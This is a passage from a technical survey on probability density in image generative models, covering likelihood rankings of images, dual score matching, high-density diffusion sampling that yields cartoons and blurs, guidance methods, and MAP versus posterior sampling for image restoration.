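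The diffusion model's ranking correlated strongly with those of PixelCNN++ (0.89) and iGPT (0.75). I-JEPA's ranking correlated less closely with those of the diffusion model (0.46) and iGPT (0.49). All four models tended to rank an image higher if its JPEG file was smaller, with correlations from 0.58 for I-JEPA to 0.90 for PixelCNN++. Images with smooth backgrounds ranked highest, and cluttered, textured ones ranked lowest.

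DINOv2 was an exception on CIFAR-10, where its ranking was unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02. Lu and colleagues suspect that enlarging the tiny images to DINOv2's input size disrupted its ranking. On larger ImageNet photographs, the correlations among DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model were between 0.54 and 0.57, and all three again tended to rank images with small JPEG files higher.

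To test how much the ranking depends on the training data, they retrained three models on only the 10 per cent of training images with the lowest densities, which were the most complex. They then trained on only the image that all three original models had ranked last. The table shows how closely each new ranking of the test images matched the ranking after full training. Where there are two figures, they come from different stages of training.

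| Training images | iGPT | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Most complex 10 per cent | 0.80, 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| One complex image | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.13 |

After training on one cluttered picture, iGPT and Glow still gave the highest densities to plain images that were not in the training data. PixelCNN++ instead ranked images largely by how much their colours and textures resembled the training image, which is closer to what an accurate model of that one-image collection would do. Glow already tended to give plain images higher densities before training, so part of its ranking comes from its design. iGPT did so only after training, though almost any training seems to be enough.

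In Glow, the ranking came almost entirely from the volume term. Its correlation with the final ranking was 0.998, compared with 0.59 for the density of the noise vector. This fits with how little the density of a high-dimensional Gaussian varies between samples.

Lu and colleagues also tested the variance explanation by adding faint noise to the house-number images. This raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10. If the explanation were right, the house numbers should have kept their higher likelihood, but their likelihood fell below that of the CIFAR-10 photographs. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance implies that 0.0064 was the standard deviation, or about 1.6 of the 256 brightness levels.) The explanation was originally derived for a version of Glow with a constant volume term, which this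 test does not seem to have used. The result still shows that pixel variance can't account for the ranking in general.

Entropy explains the result much better. Noise of this size has an entropy of about 2.8 bits per dimension, so no model can average fewer bits per dimension than that on noisy images. Clean images of house numbers averaged 2.39 in the 2018 experiment. Noise too faint to affect the variance can therefore add a lot of unpredictable detail.

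Lu and colleagues report that subtracting the JPEG size from Glow's figures did not remove the preference. The corrected ranking still correlated with JPEG size at 0.96. This may not be a fair test of Serrà and colleagues' method, which requires lossless compression. Ordinary JPEG files discard detail and are smaller than lossless files, so subtracting their size may correct too little.

### Dual score matching

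These experiments show how networks rank images, but not whether the estimated densities are accurate. Guth and colleagues, whose ImageNet density estimates appear in the first section, developed a training method, dual score matching, to make such estimates more reliable. Lu and colleagues used the diffusion model released with that work.

An ordinary diffusion network learns the score, the slope of the log density. Comparing the heights of two separate peaks means adding up the slope along a path between them. If the path crosses a region without data, the learned slope there is unreliable, and so is the comparison. But the peaks merge when enough noise is added, so a path can go up through the noise levels from one peak and come down to the other without leaving the regions with data. Comparing the peaks along this path also requires knowing how the log density changes with the amount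 of noise.

Dual score matching learns both kinds of slope with a network that outputs a single number, U(y, t). This number is an estimate of −log p for an image y with Gaussian noise of variance t. Training works as follows, for images with d pixels:

1. Take a real image x, choose a variance t at random and add noise to obtain y.
2. Adjust the network so that the gradient of U with respect to y is close to (y − x)/t. This is the usual denoising task of a diffusion model.
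3. Adjust it so that the derivative of U with respect to t is close to d/(2t) − |y − x|²/(2t²).
4. After training, add a constant to U so that its average at the highest noise level equals the entropy of a Gaussian with variance t. At that level the noise hides the image almost completely, so the correct value is known.

Setting t to zero then gives the density of a clean image in one step. The network rated 50,000 images in 12 seconds.

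Guth and colleagues tested the method on an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Half the samples lie near radius 32 and half near radius 126. The inner shell has a far smaller volume, so its density is about 10⁶⁰² times higher. Ordinary score matching got the relative density of the shells wrong, and its estimate varied with the network's random starting values. Dual score matching recovered the true density. The test was fairly easy because the model had the general formula for such a mixture built in and had to learn only its coefficients.

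The mixture also shows why density is such a poor guide to how common something is. Both shells are equally common, yet their densities differ by a factor of 10⁶⁰². If the inner shell held only one sample in a million, its density would still be about 10⁵⁹⁶ times higher. Guth and colleagues similarly explain that images of house numbers have high density because the volume a kind of image occupies affects its density much more than its frequency does.

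Two networks trained on separate sets of 10 or 100 photographs assigned very different densities to the same photograph. With 100,000 photographs each, they nearly agreed, although agreement on the densest images required the most data. They still differed by about 0.1 decibels per dimension, compared with typical differences of about 10 between photographs. For a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, 0.1 decibels per dimension is a factor of about 10⁴¹ in density. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to compare most photographs, but not to identify the densest one.

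### Why photographs do not fill a thin shell

The log densities of the ImageNet test photographs are skewed, with a long tail of high-density images. They closely fit a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many independent random numbers. The fitted parameters give a standard deviation of about 3,800 nats. If the 4,096 pixels were independent Gaussian numbers, the standard deviation would be only 45 nats.

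A thin typical set requires independent contributions to the log density, and photographs lack this independence because some properties, such as contrast, affect all pixels at once. Guth and colleagues found that raising the contrast lowers the density. For images of 4096 pixels, doubling the contrast of a group of images multiplies the volume it fills by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ and divides its density by the same factor. The difference in log density therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, not to its square root as it would if the contributions were independent.

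A similar model produces the Gumbel shape. Suppose an image's direction from the centre is random and its distance r is exponentially distributed. The volume available at distance r grows roughly as rᵈ, so the log density is approximately −d log r. The negative logarithm of an exponential variable has a Gumbel distribution, so the log density approximately does too.

The amount of detail in an image also matters. For each photograph, Guth and colleagues estimated the number of independent directions in which it could vary and remain plausible. Plain images with high probability density had few such directions, even for very small changes, while textured images could vary in nearly all 4,096.

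A typical set can still be defined for photographs, but it is no longer thin. Including most photographs requires a tolerance of several thousand nats, which also lets in many images that are nothing like photographs. The standard deviation of log-likelihood on ImageNet is about 1.4 bits per dimension, more than the gap of 1.07 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and house numbers. These figures come from different collections, but they may help explain why testing one image at a time is hard. The 2019 test works better on batches because the images in a batch are independent, so averaging over ten of them narrows the spread by a factor of about three.

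### A property of images or of networks

The studies by Guth and colleagues and Lu and colleagues seem to support different conclusions. Two networks trained on different photographs learned nearly the same densities, as expected if the densities were a stable property of photographs. But Glow and iGPT produced nearly the same ranking after training on a single cluttered image, from which they cannot have learned that plain images have high density.

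Neither result is conclusive. Networks of the same design share the same biases, so their agreement shows that the choice of photographs made little difference, not that the densities are correct. Guth and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their training does not control the density of images unlike the data. The single-image result concerns only the order of the images, and two models can agree on the order while their densities differ by thousands of powers of ten. The networks that Guth and colleagues trained on very few photographs did give widely different densities. Lu and colleagues retrained Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++ but not the diffusion model, so its ranking might change if it were trained on one image.

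An accurate density should be related to compressed size, because for a perfect model, −log₂ p(x) is the length of the best possible code for an image x. The correlation with JPEG size is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

For ordinary photographs, a model's samples give some evidence of whether its density is biased towards plain images. If the density of plain photographs were 1,000 times too high relative to textured ones, the ratio of plain to textured images among the samples would also be 1,000 times too high. A good model generates both kinds in roughly the right proportions, so a general bias towards plain images can explain only a tiny part of density differences as large as 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. This reasoning applies to models whose density and samples come from the same distribution, such as flows and autoregressive models, but not to DINOv2 or I-JEPA.

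It also leaves out images that a model almost never generates. A network could assign far too high a density to uniform colours or house numbers and still give them a negligible total probability. The ranking among ordinary photographs is probably mostly accurate, while the densities of unfamiliar images depend heavily on the network. A better model would have a less plain mode only if plain images are not truly the densest.

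The simplest experiment that could separate the two explanations is to compare the compressed sizes of a model's samples with those of new photographs. If a given size is twice as common among the samples as among the photographs, the model assigns images of that size twice the probability it should, on average. Another experiment is to repeat the single-image training with the network from Guth and colleagues and compare its densities, as well as its ranking, with those of networks of other designs.

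A more demanding test would treat each photograph as a list of numbers and apply the same rotation to all of them. Rotation preserves volume, so every photograph would keep its true density, but even the plainest ones would look like noise. If a network trained on the rotated photographs ranked them in the original order, the ranking would be a property of the data. If it instead gave its highest densities to images that look plain, the preference would come from the network. Networks designed for ordinary pictures would probably learn the rotated ones poorly, so the test would need a network that does not assume neighbouring pixels are related.

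## Searching diffusion models for their densest images

The studies in the previous section ranked existing images, but finding the densest possible images requires a search. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) devised one for diffusion models in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. It returned blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurs, with far higher densities than any images the same models produce by ordinary sampling.

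### Tracking density during generation

A diffusion model can turn noise into an image along a deterministic path or along a random one, where the sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step. The first section gave a formula for computing density along the deterministic path. That formula requires second derivatives of the log density, which roughly double the cost of each step, and it does not apply to the random sampler, which often produces better images. Karczewski and colleagues derived a formula for the random sampler:

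change in log p = −(f × D + ½ g² |score|²) dt + g × score · dW

Here D is the number of dimensions, dW is the fresh noise, and f and g are fixed functions that set how fast the noise schedule rescales the image and adds noise, respectively. Time runs backwards from noise to image, so dt is negative. The second derivatives cancel out, and the sampler has already computed the remaining terms, so finding the density takes no extra computation.

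The formula is exact only if the score is exact, and with a learned score its estimate is too high on average. A companion formula that runs from image to noise gives an estimate that is too low on average, so neither estimate's average error can exceed the average gap between them. For 512 samples from each of two CIFAR-10 models, the new estimates had correlations of 0.996 and 0.999 with those from the deterministic path.

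### The most probable image behind a noisy one

Searching all images at once is too hard, so Karczewski and colleagues stop the ordinary sampler partway, at a noisy image x_t, and look for the most probable clean image behind it. By Bayes' rule, a candidate x₀ has the log density

log p(x₀ | x_t) = log p(x_t | x₀) + log p(x₀) − log p(x_t)

The first term falls as the candidate moves away from the noisy image, the second is the candidate's own log density, and the third is the same for every candidate. If x_t contains little noise, the candidate has to stay close to it. If x_t is almost pure noise, the first term hardly matters and the search is free to go almost anywhere. (The best candidate is a MAP estimate, which some methods for restoring damaged photographs also seek.)

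The mode-tracking equation follows this best candidate as the noise level s falls from t to zero. At a peak, the gradient of the log density is zero. As s falls, the peak moves, and the candidate y has to move with it so that the gradient stays at zero. Solving for the required velocity gives

dy/ds = f y − g² × score(y) − ½ g² A⁻¹ ∇Δ log p_s(y)

where A is a matrix built from the second derivatives of the log density, and ∇Δ log p_s is a vector built from the third derivatives.

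Two obstacles make this equation impractical for images. First, a step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as evaluating the score for CIFAR-10 images, and roughly 400,000 times as much for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Second, the highest peak may not move smoothly as the noise falls. Suppose the data are single numbers clustered around −2.5, −1.5 and 1, with about 27, 27 and 45 per cent of the probability. With enough noise, the two clusters on the left merge into one peak that is higher than the one on the right. As the noise falls, they separate into two peaks, each lower than the one on the right, and the mode jumps from about −1.8 to about 0.9, with no smooth curve connecting the two.

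The practical sampler simply drops the last term:

1. Choose a noise level t, and run the ordinary sampler from pure noise down to t.
2. From there, follow dy/ds = f y − g² × score(y) down to zero noise.

The second step is the random sampler without its fresh noise, much as removing the noise from Langevin dynamics turned a sampler into an optimiser in the first section. If the data are Gaussian, the third derivatives are zero, so dropping the term loses nothing and the sampler reaches the mode, apart from a tiny error from the last trace of noise. For any other data, this is not guaranteed, and the sampler may end at a point that is denser than ordinary samples but is not the densest image behind x_t, let alone the densest overall.

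The ordinary deterministic sampler follows the same equation, but with ½g² in place of g². The high-density sampler is therefore equivalent to the ordinary one with the score doubled once the noise level falls below t.

### Blanks, cartoons and blurs

For a CIFAR-10 model, Karczewski and colleagues compared the high-density output with 512 ordinary samples generated from the same noisy image. They repeated this at several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher density, given the noisy image, than the high-density output. They also compared average densities across several models, which the table gives in bits per dimension (lower values mean higher density). The last two columns differ in how much noise remained when the high-density phase began.

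| Model | Ordinary samples | High-density, less noise | High-density, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 2.65 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.10 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 | −2.58 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 | −0.66 |

A face image has 196,608 dimensions, so a gap of 5.02 bits per dimension makes the denser outputs about 2⁹⁸⁷⁰⁰⁰ times as dense as ordinary samples.

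The results for the face and church models also show that the sampler does not reliably find the global mode. A perfect search should generally reach higher densities when it starts from more noise, because it has more freedom, but with these two models the sampler reached lower densities.

Bits per dimension are usually calculated by treating each of the 256 brightness levels as one unit wide. An image stored with 256 levels can't have fewer than 0 bits per dimension, because its probability can't exceed one. The negative figures therefore mean that the density has peaks much narrower than one brightness level, so some of the extreme density at these points reflects differences too fine for an image file to record.

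The outputs' appearance depends on the noise level. Starting from high noise gives blank images, moderate noise gives cartoons with flat colours and little texture, and low noise gives blurs. Karczewski and colleagues stress that the training sets contain no cartoons. The absence is clearest for the faces and churches, since ImageNet has a category for comic books. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, also produced cartoons and blurs, even when the prompts began with "A photo of". Its training images came from the web and include drawings, so its cartoons are weaker evidence that a model can produce them without having seen any.

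Two further experiments used FFHQ-256, the collection of face photographs. Blurring a test photograph always raised its density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Log-likelihood also had a correlation of −0.97 with PNG file size, so images that compressed to smaller files tended to have higher densities. The correlation is probably weaker for ordinary photographs, because 1,152 of the 1,344 images were blurred copies, which widened the range of both quantities.

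### Broken images at low density

Karczewski and colleagues began this work in response to a paper that located the problem in low-density images. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) asked why diffusion models need guidance, a standard technique for improving their samples. They trained a small network on two-dimensional data with thin, branching shapes. Without guidance, it generated many points far outside the true distribution. In an image model, such points would be unrealistic or broken images.

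They attribute these outliers to training. Like maximum likelihood, diffusion training heavily penalises a model that assigns too little density to a real example, so a network that can't reproduce the exact shape of the data spreads its density too widely. The outliers resemble the unreliable tail of language models.

Guidance uses two networks, a good one (D₁) and a worse one (D₀). At each step, both estimate the clean image, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

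D_w = w × D₁ + (1 − w) × D₀, with w greater than 1

In terms of densities, this moves the image uphill on

p₁(x) × [p₁(x) / p₀(x)]^(w − 1)

In the usual version, classifier-free guidance, only D₁ is given the category or prompt that the image should match. D₀ has a harder task and learns a more spread-out density. Away from the data, p₁ falls faster than p₀, so the ratio p₁/p₀ increases towards the data, and guidance removes outliers by pushing images in that direction. It also pushes images towards the most recognisable examples of their category, which reduces variety.

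To separate the two effects, Karras and colleagues gave both networks the same information but made D₀ smaller and trained it for less time. They call this autoguidance. It set records on ImageNet, with an FID of 1.01 at 64 by 64 pixels and 1.25 at 512 by 512. (FID measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better.)

Autoguidance depends on the two networks making similar errors, with the worse network making larger ones. To test this, the researchers damaged a good model by randomly switching off 5 per cent of its units, which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. A copy with 10 per cent switched off had an FID of 15.00. Guiding the first damaged model with the second brought the FID back to 2.55. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) applies the same idea without a second model, by randomly switching off units in the main model during sampling to get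 the worse prediction.

Two experiments with artificial data support the idea that models are unreliable where density is low. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared learned scores with exact ones. On a mixture with elongated clusters, standard denoising networks made their largest errors in the low-density tails, although on a simpler mixture they were accurate even where data were sparse. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* (2026) started generation from the midpoint between two noisy examples. When the noise was low enough for the examples to lie near separate peaks, the midpoint fell in a low-density gap between them, and the model rarely recovered from there.

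The findings about the two extremes are compatible because guidance avoids outliers without simply maximising density. It follows a ratio of two densities, so a blank image to which both networks assign a very high density gains little from it. Karras and colleagues also tried simply multiplying the score by a constant greater than one. In two dimensions, this concentrated the samples but left the outer branches empty. With images, it tends to reduce variety and produce oversimplified details and monotonous textures. The high-density sampler uses a factor of two, and its cartoons look like an extreme version of that result.

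Strong guidance also causes problems, including oversaturated colours and simplified compositions. One reason is that the guidance formula holds at each noise level separately, but following it from noise to image does not generally produce samples from the sharpened distribution. In *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sample from that distribution directly. On artificial data, their model matched the correct distribution, while ordinary guidance visibly did not.

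On ImageNet, errors in the learned densities caused problems for Falkiewicz and colleagues. Their method weights each training image by a ratio of two learned densities raised to the power ω − 1, so an error of ε nats in the log ratio multiplies the weight by exp((ω − 1)ε). With ω = 4, an error of 5 nats changes the weight by a factor of about 3 million. A few images, whose estimated densities may have been wrong, received nearly all the weight, so the researchers had to shrink the differences between weights and cap the largest ones.

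### Setting the density of a sample

If both extremes are bad, it would be useful to choose a density in between. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) studied two ways to do this in *Devil is in the Details*.

The simpler one, prior guidance, multiplies the starting noise vector by a constant and then generates an image deterministically. Song and colleagues had noticed in 2021 that a constant below 1 gives a similar image with less detail. Shortening the vector moves it towards the centre of the Gaussian, which raises its density as noise, but it isn't obvious that this also raises the density of the resulting image. It does so, at least for small changes, if

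∇log p₀(x₀) · [(∂x₀/∂x_T) ∇log p_T(x_T)] ≥ 0

The expression in square brackets is the direction in which the image x₀ moves when the noise vector x_T moves towards the centre. The condition, called score alignment, is that the density of images does not decrease in that direction. It does not hold for every possible model, but one can test it for any given noise vector. It held for 97 per cent of random noise vectors in a CIFAR-10 model and for 100 per cent in EDM2, a model of ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels.

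A noise vector's length can change only slightly before it falls outside the normal range. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, shortening a noise vector of average length by 3 per cent gives it a higher density than 99 per cent of random ones.

Unlike prior guidance, density guidance can target a particular density, because it prescribes how fast the log density should change at each step and makes the smallest change to the sampler's direction that achieves this. The required correction always points along the score. If the score were exact, the log density would change at the prescribed rate.

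The difficulty is to choose a realistic course. A density that is normal for one kind of image may be extreme for another, and in EDM2 the typical densities of foxes and whistles differ considerably. Measuring the normal range for every possible text prompt would be impossible. Karczewski and colleagues therefore use an approximation that needs no such measurements. To aim for the quantile q of the density, the sampler multiplies the score by

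η = 1 + √(2D) × Φ⁻¹(q) / |σ × score|²

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations above the average that corresponds to q in a bell curve. For q = 0.99, this number is 2.33. At high noise levels, the squared length in the denominator is close to D. In 3,072 dimensions, aiming for the 99th percentile therefore means lengthening the score by only about 6 per cent, while the high-density sampler lengthens it by 100 per cent.

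Within this narrow range, the images remain realistic. Higher density makes them smoother, and lower density gives them richer textures. The results look very similar to those of prior guidance. A random version of density guidance adds fresh noise only in directions that leave the log density unchanged. Noise added early changes the image's composition, while noise added late changes only the details.

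Density correlates most strongly with visible detail when images are still somewhat noisy. In EDM2, the correlation between negative log density and PNG size peaked at 0.84, at a noise level where the signal was 2.7 times as strong as the noise. It was weaker for clean images. Karczewski and colleagues therefore apply density guidance only down to that noise level.

Low density can also refer to unusual content rather than rich texture. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) wanted to generate unusual examples of a category. They found that a diffusion model's own likelihood estimates did not match human judgements of what was unusual, so they measured density among the features of an image classifier instead. Steering generation towards low density in these features produced novel images, but steering too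 hard produced very poor ones. To prevent this, they added a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

### Do the cartoons come from the model or the data?

The blurs would probably appear even with a perfect model. When x_t contains little noise, the clean images that could have produced it differ mainly in fine texture. If their distribution is roughly Gaussian, its mode is their average, and averaging many textures gives a smooth surface. The blur is then an atypical mode, like the all-heads sequence.

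The density of blurred images may also be truly high. A kind of image that occupies very little volume can be both rare and extremely dense, as with the house numbers in the previous section. Karczewski and colleagues offer a related explanation, that density mostly reflects how many ways an image can vary locally, and that cartoons and blurred images can vary in only a few ways.

This argument is less convincing for cartoons, because it requires the data to contain at least a few of them. If no photograph of a face has perfectly flat colours, the true density of a cartoon face could be zero. Cartoons don't appear among ordinary samples, which shows that their total probability is small but not that their density is right.

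The search also uses the network on images unlike those it was trained on. Each training image has a known amount of noise. Once the high-density sampler stops adding fresh noise, its images become cleaner than the training images for each noise level. In the 2025 paper, Karczewski and colleagues note that learned scores are accurate only for typical noisy images, and that pushing the density too far leads to nonsense. The densities they report for the finished cartoons come from the same networks, so a network error that affects the search could also affect the measurement.

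The choice of coordinates seems a less likely explanation. Stable Diffusion generates images in a compressed code instead of in pixels, and a nonlinear network converts between the two. The densest images in that code could have looked different, but they were also cartoons and blurs. A peculiarity of the pixel scale alone therefore can't explain the result, though a property it shares with the code still could.

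Guth and colleagues came closest to an independent replication, using a different training method and a different kind of search. They started from ten images and changed each one in 1,000 small steps to increase its log density. Starting images with low or medium density generally became smoother, with some visual artefacts. The largest gain was 8.2 decibels per dimension, which multiplied the image's density by about 10³³⁵⁹. The search did not increase the density of the five densest starting images.

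This search did not find the global mode either. A uniform grey image was denser than any of the photographs, and reducing a photograph's contrast raised its density. There was therefore a path of increasing density from a photograph to uniform grey, but the search did not follow it to the end. Guth and colleagues report numerical instabilities near very dense images.

The agreement between their networks trained on separate photographs is evidence that smoother photographs really do have higher density, but it is weak evidence about cartoons, which are unlike the training data. In 2026, Falkiewicz and colleagues cited the cartoon result as further evidence that density and visual quality differ, but they did not test that result.

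A more direct test would be to train two face models on separate halves of the photographs and compare the densities they assign to the same cartoons. If these densities differed much more than they do for photographs, the cartoons' densities would be largely unreliable. If they were similar, the models could still share an error. Researchers could check for this by training a model on artificial faces drawn from a known distribution and testing whether the cartoons' true density is as high as the model's estimate.

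## Restoring images and generating 3D objects

A program that restores a damaged photograph can search for the most probable original or draw one at random from the possible originals. The same diffusion model can be used for both methods, which allows a direct comparison. Programs that generate 3D objects from text descriptions can also use either method.

### The mode, the mean and a sample

Let x be the original image and y the damaged version. The damage might hide half of the image, shrink it or blur it, and it usually adds some noise. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of a candidate x is

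p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

The likelihood p(y | x) is high if damaging x would produce something close to y. The prior p(x) comes from a diffusion model of undamaged images, and p(y) is the same for every candidate. The MAP estimate is the candidate with the highest posterior density. The posterior mean averages all candidates, weighted by their posterior probability, and posterior sampling draws one candidate at random according to the same probabilities.

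Suppose x is the brightness of one patch. In half of all images the patch is dark, with a brightness near 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. In the other half it is bright, near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A sensor with a typical error of 0.5 reads 0.7. Multiplying likelihood by prior gives a 31 per cent probability that the patch is dark and a 69 per cent probability that it is bright. The posterior density is still 2.2 times as high at the dark peak as at the bright one, because the dark peak is five times narrower.

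| Answer | Brightness | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Posterior mean | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Posterior sample | near 0 (31%) or near 1 (69%) | 0.43 |

The MAP estimate is dark, which is wrong 69 per cent of the time. The mean has the smallest squared error, but almost no image contains that shade. A sample always has a realistic brightness and is correctly dark or bright 57 per cent of the time.

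The mode fails here only because the less probable peak is narrower. If both peaks were equally wide, the MAP estimate would be bright, and it would be right more often than a sample. In many dimensions, however, small differences in width produce huge differences in height. If the patch had 100 pixels that varied independently around dark or bright, narrowness alone would make the dark peak higher by a factor of 5¹⁰⁰.

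### Pixel error against realism

The sample's squared error in the table is twice that of the mean. This holds for any posterior, because given y, the original and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance V, the original lies an average squared distance V from the mean, and the sample's own variance adds another V to its squared distance from the original. Researchers usually report the error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Higher is better, and doubling the squared error lowers the PSNR by 3 decibels.

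*Inverse problems with diffusion models* (Gutha, Vinuesa and Azizpour, 2026) summarises a more general result from Blau and Michaeli (2018). The posterior mean achieves the best PSNR but often looks unrealistic, and no restoration method can reach the highest realism without losing some accuracy. Realism is highest when the restored images, taken together, have the same distribution as real ones. Exact posterior sampling meets this condition, but its PSNR is 3 decibels lower than the posterior mean's.

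Like the search for the most probable translation, the MAP estimate maximises the chance of an almost exact match and treats every other answer as equally bad. It is not designed to be best on either measure.

Posterior sampling also has a strong guarantee in compressed sensing, which means reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has numbers. In 2021, Jalal and colleagues proved that with random Gaussian measurements, posterior sampling needs close to the smallest possible number of measurements, whatever the prior. Part of the argument starts from any method that returns an estimate within a distance r of the original 99 per cent of the time. Given the measurements, a posterior sample has the same distribution as the original, so it is also within r of that estimate 99 per cent of the time. At least 98 per cent of the time, both are within r of the estimate and so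 at most 2r apart. Posterior sampling is therefore nearly as reliable as the best method, even if nobody knows what that method is. The MAP estimate has no such guarantee. In the example with the patch, it is right 31 per cent of the time, while always answering "bright" would be right 69 per cent of the time.

### When the observation determines most of the image

Without an observation, the images with the highest density were blanks, cartoons and blurs. An observation rules out most of these, because a blank image does not match a half-visible photograph. The mode can then be atypical only in details that the observation does not determine.

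Suppose that, given an observation, the 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 colour image have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of one brightness level (out of 256). A typical posterior sample then has a log density about 98,000 nats below that of the mode, yet the two images differ by only about one brightness level per value, which nobody would notice. The density gap is large because so many values are uncertain, but the visible difference depends on how uncertain each one is. Using the mode does more harm when a large region is missing or blurring has removed all the texture, since many different details could then fit the observation.

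### Variational mode-seeking loss

Gutha and colleagues argue that most users of restoration software want one plausible image and not a faithful spread of possibilities, and that the MAP estimate suits them better. Their method starts from noise and lowers the noise level in steps, as ordinary generation does. At each level it adjusts the noisy image x_t to minimise what they call the variational mode-seeking loss:

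loss(x_t) = KL( p(x₀ | x_t), p(x₀ | y) )

The first distribution contains the clean images x₀ that could lie behind x_t, and the second is the posterior. As the noise falls to zero, the first shrinks to a spike at x_t, and the loss is lowest when the spike sits at the highest point of the posterior. If the damage is a linear operation H, such as masking or blurring, the loss has an exact formula. Gutha and colleagues leave out two terms that are expensive to compute and vanish as the noise does, which gives

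|y − H D(x_t)|² / 2σ_y² − log p(x_t) − |D(x_t) − x_t|² / 2σ_t²

Here D(x_t) is the network's estimate of the clean image, and σ_y and σ_t are the noise levels of the observation and of x_t. The first term penalises images that do not match the observation. The method needs only the gradient of this formula, so it never computes the density itself.

They tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 faces. The table gives the ImageNet results for observations without noise. LPIPS measures how much a restoration differs from the original in the features of a trained network, so lower is better, as with FID. DAPS is a posterior sampler, and MAP-GA is an earlier MAP method from the same group. The figures for the new method come from runs that rescaled its gradient steps.

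| Task | DAPS (LPIPS, FID) | MAP-GA (LPIPS, FID) | New method (LPIPS, FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing half | 0.365, 93.6 | 0.290, 80.8 | 0.262, 74.2 |
| Enlarging four times | 0.244, 69.7 | 0.273, 76.1 | 0.196, 58.6 |
| Removing strong blur | 0.593, 227.9 | 0.459, 194.9 | 0.367, 165.2 |

The new method used about 1,000 network evaluations per image, while DAPS used 4,000. On faces the gains were smaller, and for blur the FID was almost the same as DAPS's (93.5 against 93.7). An FID from 100 images is also a rough estimate. Still, a method that aims for the mode clearly did well, even with half of the image missing.

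It is much less clear that the method finds the mode. Gutha and colleagues write that finding the exact MAP estimate is extremely hard, so they accept whichever peaks the optimiser reaches. The method also adds fresh noise after each round of optimisation, so different runs can end at different peaks. In a test with two-dimensional data, its outputs clustered around several peaks of the posterior.

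When the observation was noisy, optimising down to the lowest noise level produced sharp artefacts. The researchers suspect either the optimiser or errors in the learned score, which could create peaks in the model's posterior that do not correspond to good images. They therefore stop the optimisation at a moderate noise level and finish with an ordinary sampler. With this change, the LPIPS (lower is better) for filling in half of an ImageNet photograph was 0.287, compared with 0.392 for DAPS.

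### Local MAP Sampling

Zhang, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2026), in *Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models*, solve a smaller optimisation problem at each noise level:

1. Use the network to estimate the clean image m behind the noisy image x_t.
2. Find the image x₀ that minimises a × |x₀ − m|² + |y − H(x₀)|² / σ_y², where the weight a grows as the noise in x_t falls.
3. Add a smaller amount of fresh noise to x₀ and repeat.

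The second step approximates the local MAP estimate, which is the most probable clean image given both x_t and y. A common family of posterior samplers uses the mean of the same distribution instead. The two methods coincide if that distribution is Gaussian, because a Gaussian's mode is its mean. For linear damage, the formula in step 2 comes from such a Gaussian approximation, so a "MAP" method and a "sampling" method can differ less than one would expect from their names.

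Zhang and colleagues state that their method neither converges to the global mode nor samples from the posterior. Each local problem depends on the noisy image that the earlier steps produced, so a series of local modes need not lead to the global mode.

They tested it on ten kinds of damage to faces and ImageNet photographs, all with noise. It had the best result in 43 of 60 comparisons on PSNR, LPIPS and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity to the original. That count leaves out FID, where the picture is different. These are the results for linear damage to ImageNet photographs:

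| Task | PSNR, DAPS | PSNR, Local MAP | FID, DAPS | FID, Local MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging four times | 25.89 | 26.72 | 83.6 | 121.3 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | 26.15 | 26.65 | 75.7 | 133.1 |
| Removing motion blur | 27.86 | 28.42 | 61.8 | 86.6 |
| Filling in a box | 21.43 | 21.25 | 109.9 | 146.7 |
| Filling in 70% of pixels, scattered | 28.44 | 30.59 | 54.3 | 33.5 |

In three of the five tasks, Local MAP Sampling is more accurate but less realistic, as expected from the trade-off for a method that leans towards the posterior mean. It is better on both measures only for scattered missing pixels, whose neighbours largely determine their values. The pattern is similar on faces, except that the two methods have nearly the same FID for the box.

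When reconstructing images or objects from scientific measurements, accuracy usually matters more than realism. Local MAP Sampling had the highest PSNR in all ten settings of three such problems. Its lead over the next best method was at least 1.5 decibels in reconstructing objects from scattered waves, but fell to 0.06 decibels in one of the four magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) settings.

### Rating restorations by their density

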